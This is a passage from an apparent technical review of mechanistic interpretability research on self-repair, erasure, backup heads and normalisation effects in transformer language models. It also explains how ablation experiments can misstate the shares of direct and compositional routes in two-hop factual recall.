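McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct contribution. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that contributed 1 unit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3 units.

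At layer 23, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance when direct contributions were compared with later changes. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. For example, if later layers always restored exactly 10 percent of the loss, a straight line would explain all the variance, even though 90 percent of the loss would remain.

The source of the compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When that layer was early in the network, changes in later attention layers contributed more than changes in the MLPs. By layer 22, the MLPs' response predicted the compensation much better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. The most predictable compensation therefore came from this reduced erasure, with hardly any from another attention layer taking over.

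### Toy models of erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show why an ablation can appear to do nothing. One component writes x, which normally equals an input signal s. A later component writes f, and the output is y = x + f. They consider two rules for f:

- **Erasure:** f = −x
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x = s, and f = s otherwise

With s = 3, the two models give these values:

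| Model | Condition | x | f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure | x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair | x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both models, x makes a direct contribution of 3, but ablating it has a total effect of zero. Rushing and Nanda's formula therefore gives a repair of 3 for both. The models can be distinguished only by what the later component writes, since in the erasure model it cancels x's contribution whenever x is present, while in the self-repair model it writes nothing until x is ablated.

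The erasure rule needs only x, but the self-repair rule must get s by another path, because x no longer carries s. Backup name movers can do this easily, since "Mary" is in the prompt. A backup for the Texas signal would have to recompute the state from "Dallas", which may be harder.

In practice, erasure is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the repair is 0.7x.

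### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and the factual prompts all had a similar form. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurred when they ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and repeated the test on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For each head, they usually focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was largest.

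Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating them still lowered the right answer's logit. This makes self-repair a less serious problem for identifying which heads matter, because a head that contributes far more than the others can lose half its apparent effect and still rank near the top. It remains a problem for measuring each route's share, which depends on the size of the effect.

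The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relationship to the loss after ablation, even when the direct contribution was substantial. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit.

An experimenter therefore can't correct the measured effect of a knockout by assuming that later components restored 70 percent of the loss. Even if the average for a head is accurate, the share restored on the Dallas prompt could be far from it.

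### Repair through normalisation

The final rescaling can offset part of an ablation's effect even if no later head or MLP changes. A head that strongly promotes the right answer often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions that remain.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Such a model computes a layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so only the final rescaling can respond to the ablation. Let r be the intact stream, Δh the change in the head's output and u the direction for the right answer. The divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, so the logit changes from r·u/S to (r + Δh)·u/S′. The change is

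Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE = Δh·u/S. The first term is the amplification of the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, which the new divisor also rescales. Subtracting ΔDE leaves the repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. A change of about 2 percent in the divisor offsets 38 percent of the head's contribution because the divisor scales the whole logit.

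For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zero ablation can greatly change the stream's length. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

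They also estimated the repair due to normalisation across many heads and models. For each selected token, they expressed the repair as a percentage of the ablated head's direct contribution, clipped to between 0 and 100. The average was around 30 percent in many layers.

This figure is rough. Without the limits, a few extreme values dominated the average. With them, an average of 30 percent could mean that normalisation restored 30 percent of the contribution on every token, or all of it on 30 percent of tokens and none on the rest. The figure is also a share of the head's direct contribution, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair. These shares differ in the worked example, where normalisation restored 38 percent of the contribution but was responsible for all of the repair.

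Rescaling can have a much smaller effect in other settings. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that it explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined when models judged statements true or false. They measured the gap between the logits of competing answers. Rescaling changes this gap in proportion to its size, so the effect may be small when the logits are close together.

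### Erasure by individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. In one experiment, they ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and found the neuron that repaired the most on each selected token. In most cases, that neuron had lowered the right answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole usually raised the right answer's logit, so measuring only its total output would have missed these neurons.

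In more than 40 percent of the selected cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP replaced at least 10 percent of the ablated head's direct contribution. The neurons that contributed most to the repair differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so removing a fixed list of neurons would not reliably prevent the repair.

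Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the last MLP change slightly and that many of these changes cancel. The few neurons that contribute most to the repair can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Picking the neuron with the largest increase also favours neurons that started with negative contributions, so the method may make anti-erasure look more dominant than it is.

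### How the sources of repair add up

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several sources of repair together in the name-completion task. They ablated heads that copy the right name and divided the result into these quantities:

- D, the direct contribution that the ablation removed
- R, the repair from weaker copy suppression
- B, the net change in all other heads and MLPs
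- N, the effect of the final rescaling

The observed loss in the logit difference, H, is then

H = D − R − B − N

In GPT-2 XL, the total repair after ablating the ten strongest copying heads was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 and other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the rescaling. The 0.51 is a net total that includes changes in MLPs and in any copying heads the experimenters left in place, so it doesn't show how much the backup heads contributed on their own.

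Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. To make the damage comparable, they estimated each model's results for an ablation that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| Quantity, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in logit difference | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
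| Copy suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smaller model did slightly better after the ablation, while the larger one kept about three quarters of the loss. The larger model had less suppression to release, and its other attention heads also compensated less. The OPT model family showed a similar trend.

Large models can still repair more in other tasks. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they ablated whole layers and used factual prompts. The name-completion results are a reason to measure repair separately in each model, since a value from GPT-2 small could be badly wrong for a much larger one.

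### Why a model might compensate

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's components in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may strengthen it in some models. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes damages components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

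Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer makes a small correction to the current prediction, and heads in several layers can make the same correction. If an ablation removes the first head that would have made it, the error remains and a later head can correct it.

Some evidence supports this hypothesis. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output to its own input made the head contribute less, as expected if the output also signals that the task is done. However, they had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of heads with certain basic functions, such as attending to the previous token. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to tasks that several heads can do.

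In both explanations, compensation is a response to the ablation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated signal in the intact model.

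## Whether backups are recruited or were already active

A component that contributes more after an ablation may be a backup that was dormant until the ablation recruited it. It may also have been active already, responding to the signal that the ablation removed. If it was opposing that signal, for example, its contribution rises because its opposition weakens along with the signal.

Ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so the component follows a fixed rule whether it is recruited or was already active, and the two readings differ over the shape of that rule. Suppose a late component contributes nothing to "Austin" when the Texas signal is at full strength, and 1 unit when the signal is gone.

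| Strength of the Texas signal | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Component that responds in proportion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation shows only the first and last columns, where the two components are identical. Weakening the signal in steps can distinguish them.

The second component may only look dormant in the intact model. The full Texas signal could be exactly cancelling 1 unit of support for "Austin" that the component gets from another source.

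### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of stepwise experiment on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether short factual statements were true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it claimed, and used only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly.

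The verdict depended heavily on one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Giving them the values they had on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, doesn't favour either verdict. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value v on a scale that they call the dose:

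λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original activation, so Δ is −4 for the true statement. A value of 6 gives a dose of +1, which leaves the model intact. A value of 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the verdict signal, and a value of 2 gives a dose of −1, which reverses it.

On this scale, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose in a standard ablation. Zero ablation of the same neuron gives a dose of −2, well past full reversal. Replacing its activation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but −3 for a pair with activations of 6 and 5. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes of up to 5.1.

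Resample ablation is even less predictable because the dose depends on which statement the replacement comes from. A replacement from a statement with the same verdict gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1. Differences in dose may therefore explain some of the scatter that earlier studies found between replacement prompts.

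### A response in proportion to the signal

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much individual later components contributed. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. The contribution is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

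Between doses of +1 and −1, they describe each component's contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core's verdict signal is absent. The slope, γ, is how strongly that contribution depends on the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on part of the signal.

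They chose the components from the weights alone, keeping those that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 that came after a core neuron, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio could be different for components chosen another way.

The fitted lines for four of these components show how much the patterns vary. The values are in logits.

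| Component | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen neuron linked to "false" | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral neuron linked to "wrong" | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Part of a Mistral attention head | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Qwen neuron linked to "actual" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The first neuron opposes the right verdict at all three doses. Removing the core's signal raises its contribution by 1.16 logits, which would count as compensation in an ablation study, although the neuron only opposes the verdict less. The second neuron looks dormant in the intact model. The third already helps in the intact model and helps more when the signal is removed, though its linear fit is loose. The fourth is a relay.

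Ahmad and colleagues count the first three as counterweights because they have negative slopes, but only the first clearly opposes the right verdict in the intact model. A negative slope is therefore evidence that a component was already sensitive to the signal, but not that it was opposing the answer.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. The typical error was about 9 percent of a component's range. The error would usually have been larger for a component that stayed flat until a threshold and then jumped.

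This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The figure of 68 counts components with a non-zero slope, whether or not a line fitted them well. For one strong Mistral counterweight, the line predicted the new values no better than their average did. Across all the components, a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's error at the new doses, although the curvature was small. Most responses levelled off beyond full reversal, so the law applies only to the range of activations that occur naturally.

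The weights partly predict which components will respond. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes matches the direction the component reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model as with the size of the slope. Still, it supports the view that the connection exists before any intervention.

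A well-fitted line can describe a component that makes almost no difference to the answer. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal in Gemma, one neuron restored 17 percent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 percent on false ones. The neuron they singled out in Llama restored about 1 percent.

The results also don't rule out true recruitment. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of judgement at one answer token, and their search would have missed a dormant component with no link to the vocabulary of truth and falsity. They accept that a component would be a real case of gating if it had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation.

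### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

Two studies returned to the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues first found backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on two of the three name movers by moving their outputs towards their values when the two names in the sentence are swapped. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to this change. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes.

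Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how far the score for the right name fell when they noised each head, then repeated the measurement with all three name movers ablated. In the table, L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10. The middle column gives the change in each head's effect, and the last column gives its slope from the dose experiment.

| Head | Change in effect once the name movers are gone | Slope γ |
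|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 (backup) | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 (backup) | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 (backup) | +0.10 | not reliably different from 0 |
| L11H9 (backup) | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 (backup) | at most 0.02 in size | −0.018 |
| L10H1 (backup) | at most 0.02 in size | not reliably different from 0 |
| L9H0 (backup) | at most 0.02 in size | cannot respond |

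The three heads with the steepest slopes also changed most in the ablation experiment, although the two studies used different interventions. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. This looks like recruitment, though the dose experiment suggests that the head responds gradually. L11H2 went from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), as did L10H7 (−1.25 to +0.27). Since these two heads support the right name when the name movers are ablated, they must get some information about it from elsewhere.

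The last three heads in the table don't fit either reading. Wang and colleagues had described them, along with one other backup, as behaving much like name movers. Each contributes about the same whether or not the name movers are present, so "backup" is a misleading name for them. L9H0 could hardly have changed its output, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third. L10H10 and L10H1, in layer 10, could have responded to the two name movers in layer 9.

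An interaction score for a single head would not have revealed this. All four backups that resemble name movers have a negative INT, so each contributes less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. The strongest name mover, L9H9, has the same pattern. Restoring it alone on the corrupted prompt raises the score by 2.575, but removing it alone from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Removing the name movers as a group gives evidence that three of the four backups and the name movers do not stand in for each other, although the negative INTs might suggest that they do.

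Counterweights can also respond to more than one source. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated L8H6, a head that helps steer the name movers away from the wrong name, the harm done by both negative name movers fell by about half. This makes it harder to match a counterweight to a specific route.

The remaining heads can also respond to an ablation in a way that makes the damage worse. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the score by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was ablated.

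The dose results for GPT-2 small are less certain than those for the larger models, because they come from only ten heads. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fits, two of the heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head that the name movers can't influence gained one. Another head, the negative name mover L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight once they also controlled L10H7, through which L11H10 receives much of the name movers' signal. An intermediate component can therefore make a nearly linear response look curved.

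### Two estimates of repair through rescaling

The final rescaling can also offset part of a loss without any component changing. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30 percent and Ahmad and colleagues' limit of 4.5 percent concern different questions about this rescaling.

Rushing and Nanda compared the gain in the correct answer's total logit with the deleted head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues instead measured how much of the change in one neuron's contribution could come from the divisor. If a change in the divisor multiplies every contribution by g, a neuron's contribution that was E before the intervention changes by (g − 1)E.

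The 4.5 percent comes from the Qwen neuron linked to "false", at a dose far outside the natural range. On true statements it contributed −2.86 in the intact model, and g was 0.890, so rescaling could account for about +0.31 of the observed change of +6.94. The contribution also went from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause because g is always positive.

The interventions also differ, because reversing the core's signal replaces one value with another and so may not shorten the stream as deleting a head usually does. Among the natural doses Ahmad and colleagues checked, the largest amplification was 8 percent, on false statements in Gemma. A rough calculation from their margins suggests that this restored about 8 percent of what the answer lost. The restored share is closer to the kind of quantity Rushing and Nanda estimated, but is still well below 30 percent.

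So the low figure doesn't refute the high one. Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron in each of three models and recommend holding the divisor fixed in any experiment that deletes a component.

### Why repair exists

Dropout or failures during training could explain why a model has dormant backups, although McGrath and colleagues found compensation without dropout and only speculated about the failures. Neither explains why a Qwen neuron pushes the output away from the right verdict by almost 3 logits when nothing has failed.

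A counterweight can be useful even in an undamaged model. It might keep the model from becoming too confident, for example by reducing a prediction that earlier layers have made too strong, which would fit the MLP erasure that McGrath and colleagues observed. Compensation for damage would then be a side effect of how the model ordinarily makes predictions.

Iterative inference also predicts a gradual response with a negative slope, since a later head would add more when earlier heads had done less. The dose experiments therefore can't show whether a component's role is to restrain a prediction or to complete it. Iterative inference fits components that already help and then help more when earlier heads do less, like part of the Mistral attention head. It fits less easily with a neuron that opposes the right answer at every natural dose.

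Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause these responses. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the pretrained versions of their four models, before instruction tuning, and the main counterweights still responded. In Qwen, the counterweights restored 22 to 27 percent of the lost margin before instruction tuning and 9 to 10 percent after it.

### When the direct route seems to take over

Suppose an experimenter knocks out the compositional route on the Dallas prompt and the score for "Austin" falls only from 3 to 2. At least three hypothetical models would give this result, so the direct route may not have taken over, even though it appears to have. Each cell adds the contributions of the compositional route, the direct route and a counterweight, in that order.

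| Model | Full Texas signal | Half the signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct route switches on when the signal is lost | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 1.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
| The direct route grows as the signal fades | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 1.5 + 1 + 0 = 2.5 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
| The direct route is constant and a counterweight relaxes | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |

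In the first two models, the direct route contributed nothing to the original answer. The 2 units it contributes after the knockout are what it can do when the other route fails. In the third model, it was already writing 2 units towards "Austin" before the knockout, which only removed what had been cancelling them. The direct route was therefore not a dormant backup in that model.

Halving the Texas signal identifies the first model, because its score drops to 1.5 instead of 2.5. The other two models have the same score at every step, so the experimenter has to tell them apart by looking at what the direct route and the counterweight each write.

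A dose experiment on the bridge would also be harder to interpret than one on a verdict. A verdict is either true or false, so a given change to the core gives every later component the same dose. A bridge could be any of 50 states, and later components might use different parts of the Texas signal. If one responds to the state's name and another to its region, the same intervention could give one a large dose and the other almost none.

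## How a knockout of one route misstates its share

A knockout can understate a route's share if later components repair the damage or part of the route survives. It can also overstate that share if it removes something both routes need. Most of the evidence for these errors comes from one-hop recall, so their size on the Dallas prompt is unknown.

### Self-repair in an additive model

Suppose the compositional route writes 3 units towards "Austin", the direct route writes 2, and neither affects the other. Later components restore 70 percent of whatever a single knockout removes, about the rate McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers of their model. When both routes are off, no signal for "Austin" remains in the model, so later components restore nothing.

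| Run | Compositional route writes | Direct route writes | Later components restore | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Direct route off | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Compositional route off | 0 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knocking out each route separately reduces the output by 0.9 and 0.6, although the routes contributed 3 and 2. These reductions are 18 and 12 percent of the joint effect, instead of 60 and 40 percent. INT is 5 − 4.4 − 4.1 + 0 = −3.5, even though the routes don't influence each other. All of INT comes from later components, which repair either knockout alone but not both together.

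Denoising overstates both routes' shares, at 88 and 82 percent. The Shapley shares are 2.65 and 2.35, or 53 and 47 percent, which hides most of the real difference between the routes.

The largest mistake is to treat whatever score survives a knockout as the other route's contribution. With the compositional route off, the score is 4.1. Crediting all of that to the direct route would give it about twice its real contribution, because later components supply 2.1 of the score.

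The ratio of the two losses is still correct here, since 0.9 to 0.6 is the same as 3 to 2, but only because both routes have the same repair rate. If later components restored 70 percent of the compositional route and only 20 percent of the direct route, the losses would be 0.9 and 1.6, and the smaller route would look larger. Unequal rates are plausible, because compensation in one-hop recall varied with the depth of the ablated layer.

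An INT of zero does not rule out repair either. If later components also restored 70 percent of the joint loss, the score with both routes off would be 3.5 and INT would be zero. The shares would be correct, at 60 and 40 percent, but every measured effect would be only 30 percent of its true size. INT detects repair only when the restored fraction changes from run to run.

### Why four scores cannot identify repair

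A model with no self-repair can produce the same four scores. Suppose both routes feed one late unit whose output levels off as its input grows. Its output is 5 with both signals, 4.4 with only the compositional signal, 4.1 with only the direct signal and 0 with neither. INT is again −3.5, this time because of redundancy.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats non-additive results from joint ablations as the signature of redundancy, and lists backup heads and self-repair among the documented examples. Redundancy is a reasonable broad label, but it covers two models whose original answers need different explanations.

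Readings from the intact run distinguish these two models. In the first, the compositional route's components write 3 straight to the logit difference and the direct route's components write 2. In the second, one shared unit writes all 5, so there is no split between the routes to recover.

Readings from the intact model can't rule out that the direct route contributes more once the compositional route is knocked out. As in the earlier dose example, the experimenter would also need to measure what each component writes after the knockout.

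Niwa and colleagues looked for this kind of takeover in their one-hop questions about a given year. They weakened the route through the subject and measured how much of the answer's recovery passed through the MLPs at the last token. That amount rose by 0.17 to 0.30 across four models, but it rose about as much in a control run without the signal that tested the direct route. Without the control, the increase could easily have been mistaken for a stronger direct route. After they subtracted the control, the changes ranged from −0.045 to 0.010, and all four 95 percent intervals included zero. So weakening the subject route did not detectably strengthen the direct route, at least in one-hop recall.

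### When the bridge survives the knockout

Texas can be present at several token positions and layers, so an ablation at one place may leave it intact elsewhere. Experiments on different models have found the bridge in different places:

- In a model trained on two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found strong evidence of the bridge at the first relation's position by layer 5.
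- *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) intervened on bridge information at the last token and found a clear effect on the answer through MLPs in layers 17 to 21.

Blocking attention to the relation words may have little effect if information about Texas has already reached the last token. This is another possible reason for the null results that Yang, Sun and colleagues reported.

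*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* measured how much a knockout's effect depends on the layer where it starts. The experiment tested three models, each on 242 to 277 two-hop chains that the model answered correctly. From the chosen layer onward, the knockout stopped all later positions from attending to the bridge position. This position is the last token of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name.

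| Model | Correct answers kept, cutting shortly before reading ends | Correct answers kept, cutting where reading ends |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% (from layer 22) | 99% (from layer 24) |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% (from layer 16) | 95% (from layer 18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% (from layer 24) | 93% (from layer 26) |

A cut that starts in late layers makes the bridge look almost irrelevant, but cutting from early layers removed 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers. How important the bridge appears therefore depends heavily on where the cut begins.

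The 52 to 60 percent that survived even an early cut are harder to interpret. The direct route may have produced them, or the bridge may have reached the last token by another path. The cut may also have damaged the direct route, because the bridge position is often the subject's own last token. A single cut could therefore leave part of the compositional route intact while removing part of the direct one.

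Patching the right bridge into a prompt is just as sensitive to depth. In a separate set of chains, injecting the bridge entity in early to middle layers raised second-hop accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, but injecting it in late layers failed. A late patch can therefore miss the bridge's effect whether it is used for noising or denoising.

If a knockout removes only 60 percent of the compositional route in the additive model without repair, the remaining 1.2 units stay in every run where that route should be off.

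| Score | Complete knockout | Incomplete knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 5 | 5 |
| Direct route off | 3 | 3 |
| Compositional route off | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both off | 0 | 1.2 |
| INT | 0 | 0 |
| "Shares" | 60% and 40% | 47% and 53% |

The shares in the last column sum to 100 percent and INT is zero, so the experimenter cannot tell from the four scores that the smaller route received the larger share. The error could be larger if a weak Texas signal is enough for the second hop, because the remaining 40 percent might then retrieve Austin in full.

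The same problem complicates comparisons between models. *Layer-Order Inversion* infers from its interventions that direct recall has more influence in weaker models or on harder queries. That may be right, but the interventions could produce a similar pattern if the bridge were harder to remove completely in those cases.

### Several ways to recall one fact

Even completely ablating the layers that normally recall Texas may not stop the model from recalling it if other layers can recall it too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such alternatives in one-hop recall. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

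On the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

1. They copy Merkel's representation from one layer into all later layers at the same position, an operation they call lock. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is where the fact becomes available.
2. They run a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English", and save the activations.
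3. They pass Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and put the Gates activations in the layers between them. This operation is called isolate. If the model still answers "German", it can do without the skipped layers.
4. Starting from the word embedding, they repeatedly make the longest skip that preserves the answer, until the fact is available. The layers they keep form the primary path.
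5. They repeat the search without requiring the path to finish by the layer found in the first step. This can reveal an alternative path.

They found an alternative that differed from the primary path for 80.1 percent of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen.

| Average over paths | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
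| Layer where the fact becomes available | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

Joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative gave another working path for about a third of prompts in each model. The search was greedy, so it may have missed others.

These results show what the layers can do under intervention, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run or they are remnants of training. Two paths can also share layers and still count as different, so some ablations would break both. The depth at which an alternative path finishes also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped feeding activations from the wrong entity into the skipped layers, the average finishing layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen.

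If the first hop has the same redundancy, ablating the layers that normally turn Dallas into Texas would undercount the compositional route. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that testing heads one at a time typically misses such joint effects, while patching a component together with its backup reveals them.

But an alternative path that finishes late may be less useful in two-hop recall than in one-hop recall. In Qwen3-8B, the second hop responded best to a bridge injected between layers 6 and 12, whereas the alternative one-hop paths finished at layer 18 on average. A path that recalls Texas that late might leave too few layers to find its capital. Repair rates from one-hop experiments could then be too high for the first hop of two-hop recall, though no result above tests this directly.

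The direct route could also have alternatives, since several sets of layers might link Dallas to Austin. Redundant recall is therefore not a reason to raise only the compositional route's estimated share.

### Parts that both routes share

Both routes start from the model's representation of Dallas, which early layers enrich with facts about the subject, so damage at this stage can affect both. In one-hop recall, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) replaced the subject's representation with versions from earlier layers. The rate at which later attention extracted the right attribute fell by up to 50 percent. The same replacement at other positions had a weaker effect.

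Sometimes a single neuron matters at this stage. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched a 28-layer model for neurons tied to particular entities and found the strongest neuron in the first six layers for 99 percent of the entities. Reversing the sign of a neuron tied to Barack Obama impaired recall of facts about him but left recall about Donald Trump near normal. Of the 200 neurons tested, 131 had an effect specific to their entity. Reversing a signal can do more harm than removing it, so these results don't measure how much each neuron normally contributes.

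A similar neuron for Dallas would probably feed both routes, so ablating it in the additive model would remove all 5 units. Someone who thought the neuron belonged only to the compositional route would credit that route with 100 percent instead of 60. Adding the 2 units lost by ablating the direct route would then give a total of 7, more than the whole logit difference.

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when experiments can reveal the effect of a treatment along some causal paths and not others. In their example, the shared variable that causes this trouble is pneumonia, which the drug AZT can cause. Pneumonia affects a patient's survival directly, and it also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival too.

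To find AZT's effect on survival without the part that runs through antibiotics, we would need pneumonia to take two values at once. It would have to affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect the choice of antibiotics as if the same patient had not. Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness because its value has to change from one path to the other. They prove that when such a variable exists, even a complete set of experiments cannot in general determine the effect along the chosen paths. Headaches don't cause this problem in the example because they affect survival only through painkillers.

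The enriched representation of Dallas poses the same problem as pneumonia. Switching off only the compositional route would require giving Oakland's representation to the components that recall the state while still giving Dallas's to the direct route. An ordinary ablation gives both the same value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, because the same earlier information passes both through the component and around it.

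The obstacle is less severe in a network than in a patient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes path patching, which lets a changed activation reach only one chosen component downstream, so an experimenter can give Oakland to one route and Dallas to the other. If the routes interact, the result may still depend on which one is changed first. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be identified in linear models despite a recanting witness, but transformers are not linear.

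The two routes may also share the bridge. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied memorised answers to invented two-hop questions, such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor. Removing the bridge signal from the residual stream showed that the memorised answers relied on it too, even though a model that has memorised the answer doesn't in principle need to work out who the mentor is.

A memorised answer therefore need not come entirely through the direct route. If a model memorised "Austin" but looks it up partly through Texas, a bridge knockout will damage the memorised answer, and the loss will be credited to composition. This could overcount composition even if the knockout hits only the bridge.

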